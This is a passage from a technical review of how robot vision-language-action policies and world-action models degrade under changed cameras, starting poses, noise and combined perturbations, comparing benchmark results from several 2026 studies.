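| OpenVLA-OFT, all groups together | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 67.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 68.4 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 2.2 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 39.0 |
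| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 21.2 | 31.9 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 42.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 79.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 53.6 |
| π0-Fast | 85.5 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 74.4 | 68.8 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 61.6 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 75.7 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 71.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 85.7 |

The table omits Fei and colleagues' tenth model, WorldVLA, which also learns to predict future images. Their other nine averaged 29% success with a changed camera and 26% with a changed starting pose, but 78% with a changed background. Changing the starting pose tests drift almost directly, because the arm begins away from the paths in the recordings. π0 succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary runs but completed only 6.0% of these tasks.

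Moving the outside camera reduces success much less when the robot has a second camera. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, which the benchmark leaves in place, and it succeeded five times as often as the version without one. In another test, Fei and colleagues replaced the outside view with a black image, and three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of runs. With both views black, success fell almost to zero. Flynn wanted this benefit from redundant sensors, and it doesn't require separate layers. The wrist camera gave no such protection against a changed starting pose, perhaps because its view changes with the arm's position.

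Extra objects on the table made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target object did. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually stands. Kirsh had warned that the cues that are easiest to pick up may not stay the same, and the target's position seems to be such a cue.

Scores under changed conditions vary widely between models, even similar ones. π0 and π0.5 come from the same company, neither needs an explicit world model to choose its actions, and their scores on ordinary LIBERO differ by less than three points. Under the changes, π0 averages 53.6% and π0.5 averages 85.7%, while the world-action models in Ma and colleagues' comparison range from 51.5% to 80.3%. X-VLA copes very well with a new starting pose but badly with a moved camera. A policy without a world model therefore won't necessarily fail under any of these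 changes.

### Robustness that is really insensitivity

Reworded instructions did relatively little harm on average, but Fei and colleagues suspected that this did not reflect a good command of language. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on the group of tasks that involve different objects. They then named a different object from the same scene, and success fell almost to zero. For example, when told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task.

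Naming a different object in the instruction creates a new task, so this failure is not degradation under a shift. But it shows that the instruction had little influence on the policy, which explains why the policy tolerated rewording.

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this to the training data. A recording may contain hundreds of images but only one instruction, and the scene usually shows what the task is, so a network can match the recorded actions from the images alone. On LIBERO-PRO, another variant of LIBERO, π0 never succeeded when the instruction named a different object, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of runs. π0.5 may therefore also be ignoring the instructions in many of the LIBERO-Plus tests it passes.

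The wording of an instruction does influence these policies when the images don't settle what to do, and unfamiliar wording then lowers their success rates considerably. Fei and colleagues therefore overstate this neglect when they use the word "completely" in their abstract. In one of LIBERO's four groups, every task uses the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 53.2% in that group, compared with 99.0% in the group with different objects. π0's success rate in the same-scene group was 39.3% with rewording, compared with about 96% normally. The average drop is mild largely because of tasks in which the instruction was redundant.

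Making a policy more sensitive to instructions can make it less robust to other changes. Xu and colleagues compare π0.5 with LangForce, a method that strengthens the link between instruction and action. LangForce succeeded in 10% to 48% of runs with a different object, depending on the group of tasks, but in only 2% to 11% when the objects had swapped places and the instruction was the same. Their own method first trains the action-generating part of the network on images alone, then adds instructions. Its better version averaged 27% success over both kinds of change, compared with 11% for π0.5, so neither method comes close to solving the problem.

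Brooks's layers also ignore most of the world, but their builder decides what they ignore. Collide can safely ignore the colour of a chair because colour makes no difference to stopping. In a VLA, the training data determine what the network ignores, which may include something the task depends on. A flat degradation curve is therefore a good sign only if the controller still responds to the input that was varied when the task requires it.

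### Slopes or cliffs

*LIBERO-Plus* sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty, but the steady fall in success from level 1 to level 5 can't show whether policies degrade gracefully. Fei and colleagues set the levels by counting how many of four models solved each task, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. The average success rate of those four models therefore has to be 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, whatever the changes were. For other models, a decline shows only that different VLAs tend to fail on the same tasks. The blurs come in five strengths that don't depend on the results, but the published tables pool them.

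Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured each change in its own units. They applied 268 settings, one at a time, to 18 simulated scenes and ran π0.5 and another VLA, DeepThinkVLA, in each. They report how much of its normal performance a model kept, where 100 means no loss and small random gains can push the score higher. These are averages for the two models:

| Change | Highest score | Lowest score | Pattern |
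|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and strength of diffuse light | 103 | 92 | Roughly flat |
| Image shifted within the frame | 103 | 64 | Falls as the shift grows, with a few reversals |
| Target object enlarged | – | 68 | Falls steadily from 0.9 to 1.2 times the normal size |
| Random errors added to the actions | 91 | 30 | Depends heavily on the setting |
| Starting pose | 89 | 14 | Depends heavily on the setting |

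These policies degrade gradually as images are shifted further or objects get larger. When the starting pose changes, the result depends on the model as well as the setting. At the worst starting-pose setting, DeepThinkVLA failed in every run while π0.5 kept about 27% of its performance. DeepThinkVLA did better than π0.5 when Xiao and colleagues rotated the image. Between 18 and 30 degrees, π0.5 got steadily worse while DeepThinkVLA hardly changed, and the gap between them reached 40.6 points.

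GR00T N1.5 showed the same mixture in *RoboCasa-Shift*, where its success rate declined gradually when the base was displaced but collapsed when images were blurred. VLAs as a class therefore have no single pattern of degradation. A gradual decline in the average success rate over 18 scenes may also hide sudden failures in single runs.

### Several changes at once

A robot moved to a new building usually faces several changes at once. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair drawn from six kinds of change. If two changes affected the model independently, its success rate under both should be roughly the product of its success rates under each. The model succeeded in 85.8% of runs with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera, so the expected rate with both was about 49%. The actual rate was 37.7%. The success rates for all 15 pairs were below the product, and the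 difference was statistically significant for 12 of them.

A new background barely affects OpenVLA-OFT's performance when the camera is in its usual place, but lowers it substantially once the camera has moved. One would not expect independent layers to interact this way. Fei and colleagues attribute the effect to entangled features inside the network. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the features.

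Xiao and colleagues went further and combined up to eight changes. The scores again give the share of normal performance kept:

| Combination | Average of 12 VLAs | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pose and errors in the actions | 16.5 | 43.0 | 52.4 |
| Four changes, including a moved camera | 8.5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| Eight changes, mostly to the images | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

X-VLA's scores match its results on LIBERO-Plus, where it also handled a changed starting pose well and a moved camera badly. The near-total collapse in the bottom row needs some caution because Xiao and colleagues chose the combinations that did the most damage to their two test models without reducing both to zero. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to an ordinary move to a new room, and part of the decline down the table comes from adding more changes.

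### How familiar the test is

High scores on LIBERO partly reflect how closely the test resembles the training data. Xiao and colleagues gave 12 VLAs new tasks of the same general type as LIBERO's, without extra training, and the average success rate was 32.9%. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, layouts, instructions or sequences of steps, it was 7.2%. OpenVLA-OFT scored 37.3% and 3.2%, while π0.5 scored 64.1% and 45.5%. These numbers may understate the policies' abilities, because a run had to finish within 1.1 times the average number of steps people needed, so a slow success counted as a failure. Some of the unfamiliar tasks also involve a new job, which is harder than doing an old job in a new setting.

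Similarity between training and test conditions also makes improvements harder to interpret. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional runs in altered scenes, which raised its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the camera angles in this training differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees.

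The gain for a changed starting pose was much smaller, from 21.7% to 30.3%. The program had produced the new training runs by replaying recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the runs that still succeeded. These runs did not include changed starting poses, and the model can't learn from replayed actions how to get the arm back on course from a different start. Of all the changes, this one tests recovery most directly, and it was still by far the hardest after the additional training. The model succeeded in at least 77.6% of runs under every other kind of change.

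Xiao and colleagues also trained π0.5 on combined changes, which raised its score under the four-change combination by 31.8 points. Training on the single changes from LIBERO-Plus raised it by 10.9 points, even though that set contained more runs. However, they tested this on only 11 new scenes, with the same four kinds of change as in training.

Familiarity may also explain part of π0.5's lead over π0. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0.5 was trained on recordings from about 100 homes as well as data from other robots and the web. A camera position that is new to OpenVLA-OFT may resemble many in π0.5's training data, so moving the camera the same distance can be a large shift for OpenVLA-OFT but hardly a shift for π0.5. The high score of π0.5 could mean that it degrades more gracefully or that the test conditions were closer to its training data. The two explanations are hard to separate without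 full access to that data, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out overlap between their tests and the models' training data.

### Real robots and separate layers

Both benchmarks use simulated tabletops, and trials on real robots seldom vary the conditions in measured steps. Ma and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task, then ran it on a real robot arm 20 times on each of four tasks. It succeeded in every run of the two simpler tasks, in 90% of runs when arranging dishes and utensils, and in 55% when pushing a T-shaped block into place. These results measure skill in familiar conditions, so they give only the starting point of a degradation curve. π0.5 has also cleaned homes that were not in its training data, which is strong evidence that a VLA can work in new places, but there is no measure of how much those homes differed from the ones it was trained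 on.

The benchmarks also count only completed tasks, so the results can't show whether a policy keeps its simpler abilities when it loses the harder ones. A policy that consists of a single network may not have separate abilities.

AsyncVLA, a system for robot navigation, comes somewhat closer to Brooks's design. A large VLA runs on a remote computer, and a small network on the robot adjusts its output to the current surroundings. Kadam and Parsa report that the system tolerates connection delays of up to six seconds and that it reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85% of trials. The small network can keep the robot going when the large one's output is delayed, much as Allen's lower layers kept working when the top layer produced no output. But the small network refines the large one's output, whereas Allen's bottom layer could avoid people without any layers above it.

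## Direct comparisons of policies with and without a world model

LIBERO-Plus scores for separately built policies can't show what a world model adds, because the policies also differ in size, design and training data. A cleaner test is to train one policy several times and change only the world model. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* and found that world modelling made a policy slightly more robust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead compared finished systems in *OpenWAM* and concluded that policies without a world model are more robust to changed conditions.

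### Three places for a world model

Ma and colleagues (a different group from the one that built Faster-WAM) started from a policy with no world model. A vision-language network reads the camera image and the instruction, and an action network turns its output into a block of actions. To add world modelling, they used an encoder, a network with fixed weights that converts an image into lists of numbers called features. During training, the policy has to predict the features of the images 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps ahead. If ẑ is the prediction and z the actual features, training adds the penalty

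0.1 × (1 − cos(ẑ, z))

to the usual penalty for wrong actions. The cosine is 1 when ẑ and z point in the same direction, so a perfect forecast adds nothing.

A policy can include the world model in one of three ways. It can be a training aid, a small extra network that forecasts from the image features inside the vision-language network. Engineers remove this network after training, so the robot runs a policy of the same size and speed as before, but with different weights. It can be a parallel stream, a second network that runs beside the vision-language network and passes its internal features to the action network at every layer. Or it can be an external predictor, a separate network whose completed forecast the action network receives along with its other inputs.

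Only the parallel stream and the external predictor make the policy depend on forecasts at run time. If either makes an error in an unfamiliar room, the error can affect every action, as an error in an LQG controller's state estimate does. The training aid makes no forecasts once the robot is working, so a policy trained with it is as reactive as an ordinary VLA. Ma and colleagues also tried a compromise that gives the vision-language network 16 extra tokens, trained to summarise the future. They remove the decoder that turns these tokens into a forecast after training, but the action network still reads the tokens.

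Wang and colleagues studied how WAMs built on video generators use the world model at run time. These generators refine random noise into future video frames over several passes, and the WAM refines a block of actions in the same way. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the success rate was 87.4% when the video and action parts worked in isolation and 92.4% when the action part could read the video part. A version that finished the video first and then derived the actions from it reached 88.0%. The actions therefore improved with access to the features inside the video network, and finishing the video first gave no further benefit.

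### Finished systems compared

The simplest comparison in *OpenWAM* is between StarVLA, a VLA, and Fast-WAM, a WAM. Neither had trained on a large robot dataset before learning the benchmark tasks. On standard LIBERO, Fast-WAM succeeded in 97.6% of runs and StarVLA in 96.6%. On LIBERO-Plus, which keeps the same tasks but changes the camera, the robot's starting pose and five other factors, StarVLA averaged 74.1% and Fast-WAM 51.5%.

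Wang and colleagues conclude that WAMs fit familiar conditions more closely than VLAs, because predicting video gives them more to learn from, but that VLAs generalise better to unfamiliar conditions. Their own WAM, OpenWAM-α, follows the same pattern. It scored 99.3% on LIBERO but 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus. On VLABench, it scored 83.4% in familiar conditions, compared with 75.6% for the strongest VLA, but only 38.1% on new categories of object, where the same VLA scored 53.0%.

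The pattern is much weaker across the full set of LIBERO-Plus results, some of which appear here (success rates in per cent):

| Model | Type | Camera | Starting pose | Background | Noise | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | VLA | 52.5 | 49.8 | 95.7 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 78.4 | 73.6 | 94.1 | 89.0 | 84.4 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | 87.2 | 75.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 89.0 |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 16.4 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 37.7 | 51.5 |
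| OpenWAM-α | WAM | 33.8 | 76.1 | 87.1 | 39.8 | 69.2 |
| Being-H0.7 | WAM | 82.0 | 59.0 | 90.0 | 93.5 | 82.1 |
| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | 75.8 | 63.3 | 88.9 | 92.7 | 82.2 |
| ImageWAM | WAM | 80.8 | 50.3 | 85.5 | 93.8 | 83.1 |
| ABot-M0.5 | WAM | 70.5 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 75.5 | 83.4 |

The best VLA beats the best WAM by 5.6 points, but the seven VLAs that Wang and colleagues list average 76.8% and the six WAMs average 75.3%. Scores within each family differ by more than 30 points, so knowing whether a policy has a world model hardly helps predict its score. Scores also vary between publications (Ma and colleagues list Fast-WAM at 49.1% overall and 29.8% under noise), so gaps of a few points between separately reported systems deserve little weight.

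Trials on real robots don't show a clear advantage for VLAs either. Wang and colleagues tested a WAM, OpenWAM-α, and a VLA, π0.5, on a robot with dexterous hands, then changed one thing at a time, such as the objects, the lighting or the background. OpenWAM-α put away 83% of shuttlecocks in familiar conditions and 53% in changed ones, while π0.5 put away 31% in both. When stacking a toy tower, both lost 13 percentage points, OpenWAM-α from 70% of the discs and π0.5 from 53%. OpenWAM-α therefore lost more in the first task and kept a larger share of its original score in the second, but it did better than π0.5 throughout. These comparisons are rough because there were only 10 to 15 runs per condition.

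### One policy, with and without prediction

Ma and colleagues trained every version on the same demonstrations, with the same vision-language network and the same training schedule. The encoder was DINOv3, which represents the content of a scene instead of its exact pixels. Their success rates on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, in per cent, were:

| Change | No world model | Training aid | Extra tokens | Parallel stream | External predictor |
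|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Camera | 48.2 | 58.0 | 54.4 | 59.7 | 55.7 |
| Starting pose | 51.4 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 53.5 | 46.8 |
| Instruction | 91.4 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| Light | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 96.8 |
| Background | 92.9 | 93.5 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Noise | 65.3 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Layout | 71.3 | 73.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
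| All changes | 71.8 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 |

Every version with world modelling beat the plain policy overall, mostly because of gains under a moved camera and image noise. Only the parallel stream improved under all seven changes; the other three versions did worse from an unfamiliar starting pose. The training aid and the extra tokens, which both train the vision-language network itself to predict, also did worse with reworded instructions. Ma and colleagues suggest that this training interferes with what the network had already learned about language.

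They repeated the training with three random seeds for the plain policy and the parallel stream, which averaged 71.4% and 76.4%. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the parallel stream also adds a network and a new source of image features, so they tested how much of the gain comes from prediction:

| Version | Camera | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 48.2 | 71.8 |
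| No world model, with DINOv3 features of the current image | 49.9 | 72.5 |
| Parallel stream, trained without prediction | 56.5 | 73.6 |
| Parallel stream, trained to reproduce the current features | 55.2 | 74.0 |
| Parallel stream, trained to predict future features | 59.7 | 76.2 |

Predicting the future accounts for 2.6 of the 4.4 points gained overall, but only 3.2 of the 11.5 points gained under a moved camera, where most of the improvement came from the added network. The external predictor's loss under a changed starting pose also came from its added components rather than from forecasting, since it scored 46.0% without any training in prediction and 46.8% with it. The exact split is uncertain because each control was trained only once and the parallel stream's overall score varied by about a point between seeds.

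### Longer tasks and moving objects

World modelling made a much larger difference to some other tests. Ma and colleagues trained the policies on RoboTwin in tidy scenes, then tested them in tidy scenes and in scenes with random clutter, lighting, textures and table heights. They also used DOMINO, a simulated benchmark with moving objects, and a real robot arm. The results, in per cent, were:

| Test | No world model | Training aid | Extra tokens | Parallel stream | External predictor |
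|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, short tasks, tidy | 53.4 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
| RoboTwin, long tasks, tidy | 30.7 | 48.8 | 57.0 | 52.9 | 47.2 |
| RoboTwin, all tasks, tidy | 52.3 | 62.3 | 64.7 | 62.6 | 60.7 |
| RoboTwin, all tasks, randomised | 12.7 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| Share kept in randomised scenes | 24 | 24 | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| DOMINO, moving objects | 10.6 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
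| Real robot, still objects | 61.3 | 81.3 | 66.3 | 82.5 | 78.8 |
| Real robot, moving objects | 28.8 | 36.3 | 46.3 | 65.0 | 56.3 |

In RoboTwin's tidy scenes, world modelling added 5.5 to 8.6 percentage points to the success rate on short tasks and 16.5 to 26.3 points on long ones. Almost all of this advantage disappeared in the randomised scenes. No version with world modelling kept a larger share of its success than the plain policy did (the shares in the table are calculated from the published rates), so world modelling did not make degradation more graceful there. The result was slightly better on LIBERO-Plus, where the plain policy kept 74% of its ordinary LIBERO score and the versions with world modelling kept between 75% and 78%.

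A robot might need a forecast at run time most clearly when objects move, because a forecast lets it aim ahead instead of reaching for where the object was. When a real robot had to pick up a moving tomato or place one on a plate, the training aid added 7.5 points and the parallel stream added 36. For still objects, the training aid did almost as well as the parallel stream. Each version had 40 attempts at each task, so the large differences are probably real.

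These trials measure skill more than robustness. Ma and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each real task and did not vary the conditions in measured steps afterwards. A moving tomato is harder to handle than a still one, but it is not a distribution shift for a policy trained on that task.

### Whether prediction errors accumulate

Wang and colleagues attribute the WAMs' weakness in unfamiliar conditions to errors that accumulate over a long prediction. The idea is easiest to follow for a model that predicts each frame from the one before. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each step adds one unit of error and enlarges the existing error by 20%. After n frames, the total is

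(1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

which is 1 unit after one frame, 5.4 after four, 16.5 after eight and 87 after sixteen. An unfamiliar scene may increase both the error added at each step and the rate at which it grows. A VLA that outputs only actions doesn't have this problem, although its actions can still drift away from the demonstrated paths.

This explanation doesn't fit Fast-WAM, whose low score is the main evidence for it. In *Faster-WAM*, Ma, Xue and colleagues point out that Fast-WAM generates no future video while running. Its video network, which learned to predict, processes the current image, and its action network reads the resulting features. Fast-WAM therefore has no chain of predictions in which errors could grow.

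OpenWAM-α generates future frames at run time, but refines them all together over ten passes instead of deriving each from the last. It also starts again from a real image for every block of actions, so errors in one predicted video can't carry over into the next. Later frames may still be less accurate than earlier ones, which may make the actions worse. But Wang and colleagues infer error accumulation from success rates, not from measured errors in the frames. A more direct test would vary the number of predicted frames in one model and keep everything else the same.

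Faster-WAM is further evidence that video prediction did not make Fast-WAM fragile. It processes only the observed image, as Fast-WAM does, and has no large-scale training on robot data. Its action network has a single layer and receives the instruction and the robot's joint positions only through the video network. Faster-WAM also aligns the position codes that the two networks attach to their features. According to Ma, Xue and colleagues, a deep action network may overfit to the limited number of robot demonstrations and lose the generality that the video network learned from far more data.

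With these changes, Faster-WAM reached 78.3% success on LIBERO-Plus, 26.8 points above Fast-WAM and 4.2 above StarVLA. Wang and colleagues' simplest comparison between a VLA and a WAM would therefore have favored the WAM if it had used Faster-WAM. The gain over Fast-WAM reflects all the changes combined, but it shows that a policy built on a video generator can be fairly robust without extra robot data.

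Long predictions also take more time to compute. On RoboTwin, Faster-WAM took 53 milliseconds to compute a block of actions and Fast-WAM took 197 milliseconds on the same consumer graphics card. LingBot-VA, a WAM that also uses its large video network to produce actions, took 7.4 seconds, which is too slow to respond when a cup is nudged.

### What each comparison holds fixed

The two main studies' results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of training a VLA to predict as well as act. Their plain policy and all its variants started from the same vision-language network, so they shared the same pretraining on web images and text. Wang and colleagues compared policies built on vision-language networks with policies built on video generators. StarVLA and Fast-WAM both lack earlier robot training, but they differ in their original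 training data, networks and way of producing actions, as well as in whether they learned to predict video.

Differences in training data probably explain much of the variation among the other systems. ABot-M0.5 predicts the same kind of pixel video as Fast-WAM and OpenWAM-α and uses the same image encoder, yet it averaged 83.4% on LIBERO-Plus. Its developers trained it on far more data from single-arm robots, the type LIBERO uses. OpenWAM-α's single-arm data came from only two sources, and Wang and colleagues report that one of them had fixed cameras. This is consistent with OpenWAM-α's score of 33.8% when the camera was moved.

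Wang and colleagues also varied the training data in a controlled experiment. They gave one WAM design 600 hours of earlier training, either on robot recordings alone or on mixtures of robot recordings and first-person videos of people. All versions then learned RoboTwin tasks in tidy scenes. The earlier training helped only a little in those scenes but much more in randomised ones. Robot recordings alone gave the best results in tidy scenes, while the mixtures did better in randomised ones.

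Earlier training can easily have a larger effect than a world model. When Ma and colleagues used π0.5 without a world model as the starting policy on RoboTwin, it succeeded in 69.1% of runs in tidy scenes and 46.4% in randomised ones. It therefore kept 67% of its success, compared with 24% for the policy without robot pretraining. Adding a parallel stream to π0.5 raised its success in randomised scenes by 3.3 points. Ma and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference between the two starting policies to earlier robot training, since they also differ in size, image encoder and action network.

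Using a world model only as a training aid avoids forecast errors at run time, but it can damage what a policy has already learned. The training aid improved the policy without robot pretraining but lowered π0.5's success rate by 5.5 points in tidy scenes and 5.4 in randomised ones. Reducing the weight of the prediction penalty to a tenth still left π0.5 slightly below its original level. Ma and colleagues think the new objective distorts the image features that π0.5 relies on for its actions.

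The number of demonstrations also matters. With a quarter of the usual number, the plain policy averaged 57.5% on LIBERO-Plus, the parallel stream 62.4%, and the version with extra tokens 48.1%. The version with extra tokens also did badly in familiar conditions, succeeding in 28.8% of runs on the group of LIBERO tasks that differ only in their instructions, compared with 77.6% for the plain policy. Fewer tokens reduced the loss in performance but did not eliminate it. Using a world model at run time can therefore hurt a policy that had too little data to learn it properly.

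### What the model predicts

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the content of a prediction instead of its length. A network that learns to predict pixels may become sensitive to anything that alters them. Under image noise, Fast-WAM succeeded in 37.7% of runs and OpenWAM-α in 39.8%. ImageWAM, which predicts a single future frame, succeeded in 93.8%, and Being-H0.7, whose encoder represents the content of a scene over several frames, in 93.5%. At first, these results seem to support Brooks's argument for narrow projections, because noise has less to disturb in a policy that represents less of the world.

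The comparison has several confounds. Being-H0.7 had much more single-arm training data than OpenWAM-α. ImageWAM is better evidence because it had no earlier robot training, but it is also a separately built system and still predicts pixels. Cosmos-Policy also builds on a video generator and scored 92.7% under noise. ABot-M0.5 shares Fast-WAM's prediction target and scored 75.5%. Because Fast-WAM predicts no video while running, its weakness must come from the features it learned in training or from how its action network uses them.

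Ma and colleagues changed the prediction target within a single policy, which removes most of these confounds. The table gives the average success percentage on LIBERO-Plus for six encoders. The plain policy scored 71.8%.

| What the encoder represents | Training aid | Extra tokens | Parallel stream | External predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene content, by image (DINOv3) | 74.1 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
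| Scene content, by image (SigLIP) | 73.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| Scene content, by video (V-JEPA 2.1) | 72.5 | 72.7 | 77.8 | 70.7 |
| Pixels, by image (ImageVAE) | 73.8 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Pixels, by video (WanVAE) | 72.4 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| Three-dimensional geometry (VGGT) | 73.4 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 70.2 |

Pixel video is among the weakest prediction targets, but the gaps are only a few points. Under noise alone, policies that learned to predict pixel video averaged 68.8% over the four designs, compared with 73.1% for those that predicted pixels image by image and 72.0% for those that predicted DINOv3 features. All three averages are above the plain policy's 65.3%. Predicting pixels is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Fast-WAM's collapse under noise.

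Results with a moved camera support Wang and colleagues' view more clearly. The policy scored 58.0% when its training aid predicted DINOv3 features and 46.1% when the aid predicted pixel video, slightly below the plain policy's 48.2%. The two aided policies have the same structure and inputs at run time, and neither makes forecasts then, so accumulated error can't explain the difference. The prediction target must have changed what the vision-language network learned to pick out from an image. Moving the camera changes the pixels that show a cup without changing the cup's identity.

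Averaged over all changes, the training aid scored above the plain policy with every encoder in the table, and its scores varied by only 1.7 points. The designs that depend on a world model at run time varied more. With V-JEPA 2.1, the parallel stream had the best score in the table, but the external predictor scored slightly below the plain policy, both in the table and on average over three seeds. In these two designs, the encoder also supplies features of the current image, so changing it changes both the target and the input. When Ma and colleagues separated the two for the external predictor, V-JEPA 2.1 was still a poor target with DINOv3 as the input. None of these designs has a dedicated gate like ANYmal's, which reduces the influence of a forecast when other readings contradict it.

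DINOv3 uses 768 numbers for each image patch, while the pixel encoder in Wang and colleagues' WAM uses 48. DINOv3 is a smaller projection than pixel video only in the sense that it responds less to details such as exact brightness and texture. A description restricted to geometry leaves out even more, but predicting it gave lower scores than predicting DINOv3 features in three of the four designs. Leaving out detail helps only if the remaining features stay stable when conditions change, which was also Kirsh's objection to Brooks.

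Each of Brooks's projections serves one layer, but Being-H0.7 and each of Ma and colleagues' policies use one set of features for every action. The scores can therefore show which shared set of features still works after the camera moves, but not whether several separate sets would fail at different times.
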